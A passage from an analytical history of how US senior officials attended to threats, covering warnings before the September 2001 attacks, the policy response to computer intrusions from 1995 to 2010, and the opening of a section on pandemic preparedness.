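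Al-Qaeda's share of the president's reading was similar. Each President's Daily Brief contained six to eight articles, and more than 40 articles between the inauguration and 10 September related to bin Laden. If the brief came out six days a week with seven articles, that is about 40 out of 1,400, or 3 per cent. This is a small share for a threat that Clarke considered first order, though it doesn't suggest that the government had forgotten al-Qaeda.

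Rice told the 9/11 Commission that the principals didn't need to meet about al-Qaeda because the administration already knew it was a major threat. This is a weak argument, since it would also have excused them from meeting about Iraq. Principals meet to settle disputes between departments, and by August the deputies had an obvious one about the Predator drone. A Predator cost about $3 million, and the CIA and the Pentagon each thought the other should pay if one crashed. Hadley ordered them to agree by 1 August, but they missed the deadline.

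Rice's better argument was that the principals should have a complete policy to consider. She and Hadley thought a plan for al-Qaeda made no sense without plans for Afghanistan and Pakistan, so they deferred the meeting until the deputies had written a policy covering all three. Clarke objected that the principals had met about Iraq and Sudan without such a review. In testimony that American Rhetoric reproduces, he also attributed the last part of the delay to scheduling. He said the deputies had finished by July, but "the principals calendar was full" and many of them were on holiday in August.

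This account of saturation is as clear as any in the public record, although the man who gave it had a grievance. But the committee met once a week and made time for Sudan, so it could presumably have found an hour for al-Qaeda. Its members lacked the time only because they, or the people who set their agenda, gave other issues higher priority.

When the principals finally met, Clarke sent Rice a note asking them to imagine a day when al-Qaeda had killed hundreds of Americans. They approved the draft directive with little discussion and spent most of the meeting on the drone. The administration had proposed 27 per cent more for the CIA's counterterrorism work, but on 10 September Attorney General John Ashcroft rejected the FBI's appeal for a larger counterterrorism budget. Bush had not signed the directive at the time of the attacks the next day.

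### The summer warnings

The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* describes the warnings of an attack that kept arriving while the deputies worked on the directive. In May Cofer Black, head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, told Rice that the threat was a 7 on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with an 8 at the millennium. The threat grew in June. On 25 June Clarke told Rice and Hadley about six reports of al-Qaeda members predicting an attack. Three days later he wrote that al-Qaeda's activity "had reached a crescendo", and one report warned of something "very, very, very, very" big.

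Bush had asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. CIA analysts answered in the daily brief of 6 August with an article called "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th item that year on bin Laden or al-Qaeda and the first about an attack in the United States. Much of the information was old, including an uncorroborated 1998 report that bin Laden wanted to hijack a plane to free prisoners. But the analysts also mentioned recent surveillance of federal buildings in New York, patterns of activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings or other types of attacks", and about 70 FBI investigations.

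Bush regarded the article as historical and found the 70 investigations heartening, perhaps because they suggested that somebody was dealing with the problem. No NSC committee met to discuss the article, and the 9/11 Commission found no sign that Bush and his top advisers discussed a possible attack in the United States again before 11 September. The analysts had told him of a danger without asking him to decide anything.

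### Why officials mobilised in 1999 and not in 2001

The two alerts differed in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say which difference mattered most.

| | December 1999 | Summer 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Suspects under arrest and explosives in a car | Many reports of a big attack, few with a place, date or method |
| Deadline | 1 January | 4 July in some officials' minds, then none |
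| Administration | In its seventh year | In its first, with senior posts still empty |
| News coverage | On television throughout the Christmas season | Very little |
| Action at home | Wiretaps and searches linked to the suspects | No plan and no clear instructions |

The best evidence is that the government did much more abroad than at home in the same summer. Abroad, the military raised its alert to the highest level in six countries, the Fifth Fleet left port in Bahrain, the embassy in Yemen closed, and the CIA worked with some 20 countries to disrupt al-Qaeda cells. At home, Clarke called in officials from the immigration service, the Federal Aviation Administration and other agencies on 5 July, but they came away believing that they could not send warnings to their field offices. The FBI told its field offices little more than to be vigilant, and the aviation agency ordered no extra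 security at checkpoints or on planes.

The administration's newness and rival priorities cannot explain the gap, because they were the same in both cases. The cases differed because the most specific reports concerned targets overseas, where agencies already knew what to do. Clarke's deputy, Roger Cressey, said that the overseas agencies had a "playbook", whereas the domestic agencies did not, and nobody told them to write one. Because the overseas agencies had both specific evidence and a ready response, we cannot separate the effects of the two here. Kingdon would expect the ready response to matter a great deal.

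The change of administration probably slowed the policy review. The Pentagon's top counterterrorism post was empty from January until after the attacks, and in March several deputies were still waiting for Senate confirmation. But Clinton's experienced team had also failed to agree on a response to the *Cole*, and Snyder found that presidents held more NSC meetings in their first year than in later years. A new president may have more time for security but still spend it on the subjects he brought with him, which for Bush included missile defence, China and the Persian Gulf.

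A deadline makes it easier for officials to set other work aside, because they can do so for three weeks but not indefinitely. Widespread worry about computer failures at the millennium had also already put agencies on alert. In 2001 some officials expected an attack on 4 July. None came that day, and Clarke's group kept the alert going, but by 27 July he reported that the surge in warnings had stopped.

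The 9/11 Commission puts particular weight on publicity. After Ressam's arrest in 1999, worried citizens flooded FBI offices with calls, and reporters questioned airport managers and police chiefs. In 2001 almost everything was secret, so no outside group could press officials to act. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the evidence that the press tended to lead presidents on defence. But the publicity in 1999 was partly a result of specific evidence, because customs officers had found a man with a bomb.

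### Why warnings fail

In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued that American officials had plenty of evidence of a Japanese attack in 1941 but could not distinguish it from irrelevant information. She called the useful evidence "signals" and the rest "noise". The 9/11 Commission quotes her remark that it is "much easier after the event to sort the relevant from the irrelevant signals".

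In mid-July 2001, reports began to suggest that bin Laden had postponed his plans, perhaps by two months. In hindsight, these reports seem to point to an attack in mid-September, but at the time the supposed delay could just as easily have been an excuse for a failed prediction.

Even a good source can produce mostly false alarms when real plots are rare. Suppose officials receive reports of 10,000 separate plots in a year, and ten of the plots are real. An excellent source flags nine of the ten real plots and wrongly flags only one in a hundred of the others. It raises 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones (1 per cent of 9,990), so an official who acts on every alarm will chase about eleven false ones for each real plot.

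| Rule for raising an alarm | Real plots caught | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source flags the plot | 9 of 10 | 100 | 8% |
| Stricter standard: 60% of real plots, 0.1% of the others | 6 of 10 | 10 | 38% |
| Two independent sources, each as good as the first, both flag it | 8 of 10 | 1 | 89% |

The numbers are invented, but the real volume of warnings may have been larger. Clarke testified that there were tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings about terrorism, and that one about a suicide hijacking would have looked like just another speculative theory. In the second row, a stricter standard cuts false alarms by nine-tenths but misses three more attacks.

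In the third row, a second source helps far more than a stricter standard, but only if its mistakes are unrelated to the first source's. The six reports Clarke cited in June 2001 would have been very strong evidence if they had been independent, but worth little more than one report if six members of al-Qaeda were repeating the same rumour. Wolfowitz wondered whether bin Laden was testing American reactions, in which case all the reports could have been wrong together. The CIA disagreed, and it was right that an attack was coming, but the 9/11 Commission could not say for certain that the summer's reports concerned the plot that succeeded.

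The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable for reasons like these. Analysts who warn more often miss fewer attacks, but officials stop listening to them. Betts also thought the worst mistakes usually came from the leaders who received intelligence rather than the people who collected it. In *Surprise Attack* (1982), he showed that victims of surprise had usually had some warning but put off a burdensome response while they waited for certainty. The months after the *Cole* bombing fit this pattern well. His argument can become an excuse, however, because a particular failure may have been avoidable even if some failures are inevitable.

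Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, was more optimistic. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) he compared failures with successes, which most writers on the subject had not done. American leaders had a general warning of war before Pearl Harbor. Six months later, before the battle of Midway, codebreakers worked out where and roughly when Japan would attack, and Admiral Chester Nimitz believed them. Dahl concluded that preventing an attack requires specific warnings and leaders receptive to them, and that general warnings are common but rarely enough.

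In Dahl's terms, officials had both specific warnings and receptive policymakers in December 1999, but in the summer of 2001 their warnings about the United States were too vague. His theory implies that the analyst with the timing signals should find out where and when before asking for a meeting. But agencies get specific evidence partly by assigning people to look for it, and they assign more people when senior officials care. Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counterterrorism, said he wished he had had 500 analysts looking at threats from bin Laden instead of two. Low attention may therefore have helped keep the warnings vague.

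In *Blindsided?* (2002), Charles Parker and Eric Stern sorted the causes of the surprise in September 2001 into three groups. Psychological explanations concern habits of mind, such as assuming that al-Qaeda would strike abroad because it had done so before. Organisational explanations concern how agencies divide work and hold back information. Agenda-political explanations concern rival issues and the political risk to leaders of pushing an unpopular priority. All three clearly apply to 2001, which is a weakness of the scheme, because Parker and Stern don't say how much each contributed or what evidence would rule one out.

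In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart focused mainly on organisational causes, arguing that the CIA and the FBI had failed to adapt after the Cold War. She counted 340 recommendations for intelligence reform in studies from the decade before the attacks, of which the government fully carried out only 35. Some of the recommendations were presumably bad, so the small number carried out doesn't prove that reform would have worked. Still, the FBI in particular rewarded agents for solving cases rather than for writing the analysis that would have connected them.

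Events in August 2001 support her. The FBI learned on 22 August that al-Mihdhar was probably in the country. A week later it gave the search to a single agent who had never worked on a counterterrorism lead, and allowed him 30 days to start. In Minneapolis, agents detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student with little flying experience who wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Tenet heard about him on 23 August in a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but considered it an FBI case and didn't raise it with the White House. The acting director of the FBI didn't hear about Moussaoui until 11 September.

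### The Bush officials' reply

One of the two main points Rice and her colleagues made in their defence was that they had a strategy under way that was more ambitious than anything they had inherited. Bush said he was tired of "swatting at flies", and the draft directive aimed to eliminate al-Qaeda as a threat. In 2006 Rice was still saying that "we were not left a comprehensive strategy", as History News Network's *A Comprehensive Strategy to Fight Al-Qaeda* reports. But Clarke had attached a strategy paper to his January memo, which the National Security Archive's *Bush Administration's First Memo on al-Qaeda Declassified* (2005) made public, and he thought the directive was essentially the same as his paper.

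The dispute was partly about what counts as a strategy. The directive had more specific plans for money and military options than Clarke's paper, and the deputies were moving towards overthrowing the Taliban, which the paper had not proposed outright. But if the two documents were as similar as Clarke thought, the review took more than seven months to produce modest improvements.

The other point was that an earlier meeting would not have prevented the attacks. This is right as far as Afghanistan is concerned. Rice expected the strategy to take about three years and Clarke's paper allowed three to five, but several of the hijackers were already in the United States when Bush took office. Clarke admitted that his advice would not have stopped the plot even if the government had followed it at once.

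Their reply is weaker on what officials could have done at home. Rice said the principals were involved in the summer's response and spoke by phone every day, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 10*. But she and Hadley did not think coordinating domestic agencies was their job, and Ashcroft assumed the FBI was doing what was needed. The Commission believed a bigger search might have found al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi, who were using their real names, though investigators would also have needed luck. It thought detaining the two men or publicising Moussaoui's arrest could have derailed the plot.

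Daily meetings like those of December 1999 might have helped by putting Tenet in the same room as the head of the FBI while Moussaoui was in custody. This seems the most plausible way more senior attention could have made a difference, but the chance was probably small, because a similar round of meetings had not stopped al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi from entering the country.

### What the Commission could establish

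The 9/11 Commission could establish who met, when, and what papers they had, which is evidence that few studies of senior attention can match. It was less able to establish what people said to one another. Clinton and Bush disagreed about their conversation, as did Berger and Rice about theirs. The acting FBI director said that Ashcroft had told him to stop talking about the threats, which Ashcroft denied. The Commission didn't find a formal summary of the principals' meeting of 4 September, and relied partly on a CIA official's memo.

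Some critics also doubted the Commission's independence. Its executive director, Philip Zelikow, had written a book with Rice and advised her on the transition. He recused himself from the Commission's work on the transition. Michael Hurley, who led the staff team on counterterrorism policy, insisted in Secrecy News' *Inside the 911 Commission* that they had left out no evidence, however damaging. The published report includes the 32 other meetings, Clarke's angriest notes and the text of the August brief, so it is hard to argue that it protected Rice much.

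A more serious problem is that inquiries that start from a disaster commonly leave out similar leads that came to nothing. The Commission's staff listed ten missed opportunities to find the plotters, but did not report how many other travellers the CIA lost track of in those years, or how many other flight students worried an FBI agent and turned out to be harmless.

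## Computer attacks, 1995 to 2010

Computer attacks took about fifteen years to become a lasting concern for senior American officials, though their attention declined once during that period. Reagan had encountered the subject in 1983 through the film *WarGames*, and players in RAND's 1995 game came away asking who was in charge. Over the next fifteen years, officials learned about the danger through a commission, an exercise, several real intrusions and a conversation in the Oval Office, and the effects of each can be compared.

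### A commission that found no emergency

Robert Marsh, a retired Air Force general, chaired Clinton's 1996 commission on critical infrastructure, such as electricity, banking and telephone systems. The commission had ten seats for federal officials and ten for outsiders, according to a Department of Commerce notice (1997).

The President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection sent its report, *Critical Foundations*, to Clinton in October 1997. Marsh and his colleagues said they had found "no evidence of an impending cyber attack" that could cripple the country. But they also found that the means to carry one out were cheap and widespread, that defences were poor, and that protection would cost more the longer the government waited. They recommended a White House policy office, a system for warning of attacks, and a council where company heads would meet cabinet secretaries.

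The commissioners' warning was honest, but they did not tell busy officials who might attack or when. To show that the threat was real, they cited the bombings of the World Trade Center, Oklahoma City and an American barracks in Saudi Arabia, none of which involved an attack on computers. These examples made computer attacks seem more urgent by linking them to terrorism, which was already on senior officials' agenda.

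### Eligible Receiver 97 and Solar Sunrise

The commission's writers also heard about Eligible Receiver 97, a secret exercise that the Pentagon had run in June 1997. A team from the NSA played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba, using equipment and software that anyone could get. Martelle (2018) reports in *Eligible Receiver 97* that the team got far enough into real military networks to seriously weaken commanders' control of their forces. One of the attackers said they had the defenders on the run by the third day and had used only about 30 per cent of what they had prepared.

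Although the exercise is known mainly for its computer attacks, documents released two decades later show that the players also faced a hijacked ship and hostages at satellite tracking stations in Guam and Hawaii. A Marine general who observed it noted how hard it was to tell a crime from an attack by a foreign state, and so to decide whether the Pentagon or the police should respond. Major General John Campbell of the Air Force said the exercise showed that nobody had been in charge of defending the Pentagon's networks, according to Route Fifty's *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999).

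Eight months later, in February 1998, somebody broke into at least 11 unclassified military systems. At the time, the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf in a dispute with Iraq over weapons inspections. Investigators traced part of the intruders' route through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, one of the few gateways into Iraq. The National Security Archive (2023) quotes John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defence, calling it "the most organized and systematic" attack the Pentagon had yet seen. Kaplan's *Dark Territory* reports that Hamre told Clinton the break-ins might be the first shots of a real cyber war, and that Iraq might be responsible.

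Investigators, who called the case Solar Sunrise, needed about three weeks to find that the intruders were two teenagers in California and an older one in Israel who was advising them. If they had known this on the first day, the case would probably have stayed with the FBI as a crime. The mistaken suspicion that Iraq was responsible brought it to the top of the Pentagon, and by the time officials learned the truth, they had spent weeks discovering that they still had nobody in charge. The truth was also alarming, since professionals could presumably do more than teenagers.

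According to a 1999 presentation to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Solar Sunrise confirmed what the exercise had found. The exercise alone had been easier to discount because the attackers were government experts and the crisis was imaginary. But it helped people interpret the real intrusion when it came, much as Dark Winter may have done for smallpox.

After both events, the services still needed the rest of the year to agree on a response. The Joint Chiefs decided in August 1998 to put one body in charge during attacks, with a deadline of 30 December, according to an Air Force background paper by Healey (1998). The Navy objected to a draft that gave both top posts to Air Force officers. It also resisted giving the new body automatic authority over the systems of any unit at a certain alert level, as the National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019)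 describes. In CTOvision's *JTF CND to JTF CNO to JTF GNO to Cybercom*, an officer who joined the unit recalls that the chiefs set it up before they had finished arguing about whom it would work for.

William Cohen, the defence secretary, approved the Joint Task Force on Computer Network Defense on 4 December, and it opened on the day of the deadline, according to the Department of Defense's *Joint Task Force on Computer Network Defense Now Operational* (1998). Campbell commanded it. Route Fifty's *Cybervillains come under fire* (1999) reported that the task force came eighteen months after the exercise and had a staff of 24.

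### The directive of May 1998

On 22 May 1998, between Solar Sunrise and the creation of the task force, Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), which made protecting critical infrastructure national policy. He announced it, along with PDD-62 on counterterrorism, in a speech at the Naval Academy (OODA Loop, 2003).

The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998) answered several of the Marsh Commission's requests. It was addressed to the vice president and eighteen other senior officials. It made Richard Clarke, the national coordinator for counterterrorism, responsible for the subject and let him join the deputies' and principals' meetings on infrastructure as well. He could advise on agencies' budgets but could not give the departments orders. Each agency had 180 days to write a plan for protecting its own systems and two years to carry it out, and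 the country as a whole was to be able to protect itself by May 2003.

The directive was a clear decision, but it came with little money. Departments had to lend staff for the national plan without repayment, and the plan's coordinating office was to close in September 2001 unless a president extended it. Clinton told officials to avoid new regulation as far as possible and to rely on companies taking part voluntarily.

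The FBI ran the largest new body, the National Infrastructure Protection Center, which had 79 FBI employees and 28 people from other agencies by October 1999. Solar Sunrise, which often gets some of the credit for both the centre and the directive, probably sped up work that was already under way. Michael Vatis, the centre's first head, told the National Security Archive that the Justice Department and the FBI were setting it up in February 1998, as the intrusions were happening. The Marsh Commission had recommended much of the directive four months earlier.

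Congress also kept up some pressure. In *National Infrastructure Protection* (1998), Vatis thanked a Senate subcommittee for "getting, and keeping" the issue on the national agenda. This is weak evidence that the hearings mattered, because officials tend to flatter the senators who oversee them, but the hearings did give Vatis a public platform.

### Moonlight Maze

The decade's most serious intrusions produced the least visible response. In 1998 the Pentagon's network administrators noticed somebody taking large amounts of information from government systems, and investigators called the case Moonlight Maze. The theft may have begun much earlier, since the first document in the National Security Archive's collection on the case is a Navy incident report from October 1996.

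By April 1999 the FBI was arranging to send investigators to Moscow to ask for help, according to an FBI memo (1999). Vatis made the case public at a Senate hearing that October. In remarks that *Networks Attack from Russia?* (1999) reported, he said the intruders had stolen unclassified but sensitive information about "essentially defense technical research matters" and appeared to be in Russia.

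Moonlight Maze, in which a foreign government probably stole military research, changed Washington less than Solar Sunrise, which was the work of three teenagers. It is hard to name an office or a directive that exists because of Moonlight Maze. The task force and the FBI centre were already at work by the time Vatis spoke, so the government may have felt that it had an answer. Espionage was also a familiar problem with its own agencies, while Solar Sunrise had looked like the start of a war. Birkland would add that the public saw no damage and no organised group could point to a loss.

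### The decline after 2001

The attacks of September 2001 seemed at first to help computer security win attention. In October Clarke became Bush's special adviser on cyberspace security, a move he had asked for before the attacks, and chaired a new board of senior officials from across the government. He then spent much of his time on a national strategy, which the White House published in February 2003. Clarke left that month, and Bush abolished the board on 28 February. Clarke's deputy, Howard Schmidt, stayed until the spring, and after that the White House had no equivalent post.

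Clarke later described handing Bush a letter on securing cyberspace. "I think he signed it. I don't think he read it," he told a conference in August 2007 (Vaas, 2007, *Former National Security Boss*). Clarke also accused the administration of cutting research on the subject against the advice of its own committee. He had fallen out with Bush by then, so his guess about what the president read deserves some caution. If he was right, Bush made a decision about the threat while spending almost no time on it.

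The evidence that terrorism and Iraq displaced computer security is circumstantial. The strategy came out about five weeks before the invasion of Iraq, which suggests a connection. The 9/11 Commission counted the principals' meetings before September 2001, but there is no comparable public count for the years after. The Center for Public Integrity also found that the Bush administration had shown little interest in funding the Clinton programmes before September 2001, so part of the decline came before the attacks.

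Responsibility for cyber security moved to the new Department of Homeland Security, which the 2003 strategy made the government's "focal point" for the subject. The department was busy with its own merger. Its cyber security chief in 2003 ranked several levels below the secretary, and he resigned after about a year. His rank was much lower than that of the coordinator in 1998, who had been entitled to sit with the principals.

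Stewart Baker, a former senior official in the department, described the problem with such moves at a hearing printed in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Cyber Security--2009* (2010). He said people compare an existing office, whose failures they know, with an imaginary one that has no flaws, then create the new office and discover that it has no budget or staff. Baker had helped start two cabinet departments and said he wasn't sure he would do it again.

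The Pentagon's work on computer security kept growing through these years. In October 2003 Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, approved a plan to treat the military's networks like a weapons system that commanders had to keep working under attack. In 2004 he split the successor of the 1998 task force into two units, one for defence and one for attack, each under a three-star officer (Warner, *US Cyber Command's First Decade*). The wars probably took senior officials' time away from civilian computer security, but they did not stop the military's work and may have helped it, because the armed forces needed their networks to fight.

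### McConnell's spare 45 minutes

The subject came up again at the White House in May 2007, during an hour-long meeting that Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, had booked to ask Bush and his senior advisers for permission to hack the communications of insurgents in Iraq. Bush agreed within 15 minutes, and McConnell used the rest of the hour to tell him that enemies could do the same things to the United States. *Hacking the Bad Guys*, published in the Washingtonian in 2010, gives the fullest account of the meeting.

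Bush pointed to the secure telephone on his desk and asked whether someone could break into it. McConnell said that if the means existed, the government had to assume its enemies had them or were trying to get them. He said that if the September 2001 attackers had instead succeeded in a computer attack on one American bank, the economic effect would have been an order of magnitude greater. Bush asked Henry Paulson, his Treasury secretary and a former head of the bank Goldman Sachs, if this was true. Paulson said it was, and that such an attack had been his worst fear at Goldman. Bush gave McConnell 30 days to write a plan.

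The story seems to have first appeared in Lawrence Wright's January 2008 *New Yorker* profile of McConnell, for which McConnell gave interviews. A year later Joel Brenner, the government's counterintelligence chief, who worked for McConnell, made the same comparison in CBS News' *Interview of Dr. Joel Brenner* (2009), adding that he meant economic damage, not deaths. The 2010 version includes McConnell's private thoughts during the meeting, so he was probably a source for that one too. The three accounts therefore rest on little more than McConnell's word, and he had reason to remember his own success.

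There is better evidence for the date. The Washingtonian's *Electric Spies* (2010) puts McConnell's warning in May 2007, and Nextgov's *The cyberwar plan, not just a defensive game* (2009) cites a former official who said Bush ordered the operations in Iraq that month. The comparison with September 2001 has weaker support, since neither McConnell nor Brenner offered a calculation, and sceptics have long thought such warnings overblown. McConnell did have some basis for it, because at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton he had worked with New York Stock Exchange officials on how hackers might corrupt banks' records, though his firm also sold services to the government.

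If the account is broadly right, the meeting is a good example of how a new threat can get onto a full agenda. McConnell did not have to persuade anyone to schedule a discussion of computer security, because he already had an hour to discuss Iraq. The people who could have objected were in the room, and one of them immediately vouched for him. Similarly, an analyst with a warning about satellite timing signals might do well to find out who is about to brief the president on electricity and ask to have the warning included.

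Attacks on Estonia may also have helped, though they probably did more to keep the plan moving than to start it. From late April 2007, during a dispute with Russia over a Soviet war memorial, hackers disrupted the websites of the Estonian government, banks and newspapers for about three weeks. Bush discussed the attacks with Estonia's president at the White House in June. But McConnell's meeting had already taken place in May, the published account of it doesn't mention Estonia, and McConnell had been worried about computer attacks since the 1990s.

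### From 30 days to a budget

Bush's order still had to go through the departments, which took until January 2008, about eight months after the meeting. Bush then signed two directives that created the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative. One of its aims was to cut the number of connections between government systems and the public internet from thousands to fewer than a hundred.

Unlike PDD-63, the initiative came with substantial funding, reportedly about $17 billion. It was also so secret that it had little support in Congress. Some congressional aides said in *Dancing Spychief Wants to Tap Into Cyberspace* (Gorman 2008) that legislators had learned more from the press than from a few briefings held only hours before the administration asked for money. The Center for Public Integrity reports that two Senate committees thought the spending was misdirected, and that the House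 intelligence committee wanted to withhold three-quarters of the money until all its members had been briefed on the covert parts.

McConnell predicted that Washington would "screw around with this until something horrendous happens". In fact, the initiative went ahead without a disaster, but by then officials were publicly describing a steady stream of smaller losses. An Air Force general said that China had taken 10 to 20 terabytes of data from the Pentagon's networks. In Nextgov's *China's Cyber-Militia* (2008), Brenner called the volume of attacks from China "just staggering".

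### The breach of 2008 and Obama's review

In November 2008 a malicious program spread through military networks, including those of Central Command, which was running the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. It also got into at least one highly protected classified network. Admiral Michael Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, briefed Bush and Robert Gates, the defence secretary, a step that the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon computer networks attacked* called exceptional. Officials suspected Russia but could not say who was responsible. The Pentagon banned portable drives worldwide, which made it harder for troops to share information.

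Bush learned of the breach in his last weeks in office, and the next steps fell to his successor, Barack Obama. Obama already knew something of the subject, because intruders had been in his campaign's files for two months. Cyber security was again the second item when McConnell gave him his first classified briefing as the Democratic nominee. The briefing was mostly about terrorism, and when Obama asked what else he should worry about, McConnell said cyber security.

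In early 2009 Melissa Hathaway, who had worked on the initiative under McConnell, led a 60-day policy review for Obama. On 29 May Obama presented the results in the East Room and called the threat "one of the most serious economic and national-security challenges we face". No president had given the subject such public prominence before. He also promised to appoint a White House coordinator, a post similar to one that had lapsed in 2003.

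The coordinator's post was weaker than Obama had suggested in his campaign. He had pledged that the official would report directly to him, but now offered only "regular access" and gave the job two bosses, the national security adviser and the head of the National Economic Council. According to the Washingtonian, Lawrence Summers, who headed the council, wanted a say over any new rules for business. Senator Susan Collins had objected to the idea of the post a month earlier, because Congress can seldom make White House staff testify. Obama did not fill the job until December, when he chose Howard Schmidt, who had worked for Clarke in 2002.

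Gates moved faster, ordering the Pentagon in June 2009 to create Cyber Command. It would merge the two units that Rumsfeld had set up in 2004 and put them under the director of the NSA. It began work in 2010 with just over 500 posts, although planners thought its headquarters would need more than 900 within two years. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defence, wrote that year in *Foreign Affairs* that the 2008 breach had been a turning point. Warner instead says that modest successes by the two units helped to convince Gates in 2008 that they should have a single commander. Both accounts could be true, but Lynn was arguing for the new command at the time and had reason to prefer the more dramatic one.

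### Three explanations tested against the dates

People who tell this history usually credit incidents, a persistent official with access, or a framing that tied computer attacks to something leaders already cared about. The table compares these three explanations with four advances, one setback and one moment when little happened.

| Date | What happened | Recent incident | Official with access | Existing priority |
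|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1998 | Clinton signs PDD-63 | Solar Sunrise, three months before | Clarke | Terrorism |
| December 1998 | Pentagon opens its task force | Solar Sunrise, ten months before | Hamre | Readiness for war |
| October 1999 | No clear new step | Moonlight Maze | Clarke and Hamre | Russian spying |
| February 2003 | Bush abolishes the cyber board | The Slammer worm, one month before | Clarke, who was leaving | Terrorism |
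| May 2007 | Bush orders a plan | Estonia, at about the same time | McConnell | Iraq, terrorism and the economy |
| June 2009 | Gates orders Cyber Command | The breach of November 2008 | Gates himself | Iraq and Afghanistan |

Incidents are a poor explanation, because every row has one, including the two where the subject made no progress. The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself across the internet, disrupted cash machines and airline bookings in January 2003, a month before the board disappeared. Incidents were also so common that a researcher can nearly always find one. If notable incidents had happened at random, twice a year on average, the chance of at least one in the twelve months before any given date would be 1 − e⁻², or 86 per cent. An incident in the year before a decision is therefore very weak evidence that it caused the decision.

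Incidents look more important if their effects can build up before anyone acts, as in Jones and Baumgartner's friction model. Bush's 2007 order followed years of intrusions that the White House had done little about, and he was willing to spend a large amount. This fits the model well, but the danger was also growing quickly as banks, utilities and the armed forces put more of their work online, so a president who paid no attention to past incidents might still have acted eventually.

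Access to the president explains the timing better. The most useful comparison is between McConnell's position in the 1990s and in 2007. He gave similar warnings as director of the NSA in the 1990s, when Clinton was reluctant to do anything that might slow the growth of the internet. By 2007 he could speak to the president in person. The comparison is imperfect because the president and the scale of the threat had also changed. The Federation of American Scientists found that the most interesting secrets in Kaplan's book concern appointments and rivalries, which also suggests that access mattered, although a historian who interviews officials will tend to hear about such things.

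Clarke's career shows that access was not enough. He had a seat with the principals from 1998 and a White House post devoted to cyberspace from 2001, but the subject still lost attention. He had lost much of his influence with Bush by 2003, so a formal right to attend meetings seems to have mattered less than whether the president wanted to listen. This conclusion is reasonable, but it weakens the theory because outsiders usually learn whom a president listened to only after he has acted.

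Computer attacks got less attention after September 2001 than their link to terrorism might suggest. Clinton had announced his two directives together and put the same man in charge of terrorism and infrastructure. The link led to the creation of Clarke's board within weeks of the September 11 attacks. But a government preoccupied with terrorism judged computer attacks by whether terrorists were carrying them out, and mostly they weren't. Tying a new threat to a bigger one can win it a place in the same office, but the two then compete for the same people's time.

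McConnell instead compared the size of the threat to the September 2001 attacks. According to the published account, Bush replied, "This is our competitive advantage for the next 70 to 100 years," and told McConnell to protect it. His answer had little to do with terrorism, and he may have been persuaded by the part of the argument about banks.

Scholars have studied this history mainly as a test of theories of framing and securitization. Ralf Bendrath, a German political scientist, argued in the early 2000s that the attempt to make computer attacks a matter of war had largely failed in the United States. Private companies owned most of the networks, and American law and custom limited what the armed forces could do at home, so policy came to rely on the police and voluntary cooperation. The preference for markets over regulation in PDD-63 strongly supports his argument.

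Myriam Dunn Cavelty, a Swiss researcher, reached a related conclusion in *Cyber-Security and Threat Politics* (2008), which combined securitization with ideas about framing and agenda-setting. She found that officials had for years called computer attacks a grave danger to the nation but had taken fairly ordinary measures against them. By the Copenhagen School's strict test, this is not a successful securitization. Her finding shows the risk of judging a threat's standing by speeches. It fits the initiative of January 2008 less well, because that initiative was secret and expensive and gave intelligence agencies a larger part in watching government networks.

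Hansen and Nissenbaum used Estonia as their main case. They pointed out that warnings about cyber security depend heavily on imagined disasters in which one failure sets off many others, since nothing on that scale has happened. This makes the warnings hard to check. It also helps explain why McConnell compared his hypothetical bank attack with an attack that everyone in the room remembered.

None of the three explanations shows why computer attacks stayed on the agenda after 2010 but not after 1998. Growing danger must be part of the reason. Another part is probably that the military work always had an organisation responsible for it, with a staff, a commander and networks to run every day, as Peters and Hogwood's findings on the survival of government bodies would suggest. Clarke's board depended on a president's interest and lasted sixteen months. The Pentagon's 24-person task force changed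 its name and its superiors several times, but each new defence secretary inherited it, and in 2018 its successor became a full combatant command, equal in rank to the command that runs the nuclear forces.

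## Pandemics, 1998 to 2026

The White House's work on disease has not lasted, unlike the Pentagon's work on computer security. At least five times since 1998, disease has gained either an official or office responsible for it at the White House or a large sum of money, and each time much of that support disappeared within a few years.

### Disease as a weapon

Think Global Health traces America's poor preparation for Covid-19 to the 1990s, when there were already warnings that the country was not ready for a pandemic. Bill Clinton responded by treating disease as a national security problem. In May 1998, after he read *The Cobra Event*, he announced a stockpiling plan meant mainly for terrorist attacks. He also gave the NSC its first health security adviser, Kenneth Bernard, but the incoming Bush administration dropped the post in 2001.

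That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people, and Bernard returned to the White House to work on biodefence. Federal grants that help state and local health departments prepare for emergencies rose from under $100 million in fiscal 2001 to about $940 million in 2002. The body that accredits most American hospitals began requiring them to prepare for emergencies such as bioterrorism, according to The American Scholar's *Pandemic Preparation*. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines against weapons of mass destruction.

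*Chronicle of a Pandemic Foretold* (Foreign Affairs, 2020) argues that the United States spent "countless billions" on human enemies and lost sight of disease, which was more dangerous. This is fair as a comparison of budgets, but the two kinds of spending overlapped. A health department that can hand out antibiotics after an anthrax attack can also hand out vaccine in a flu pandemic, and it might never have got the money for flu alone.

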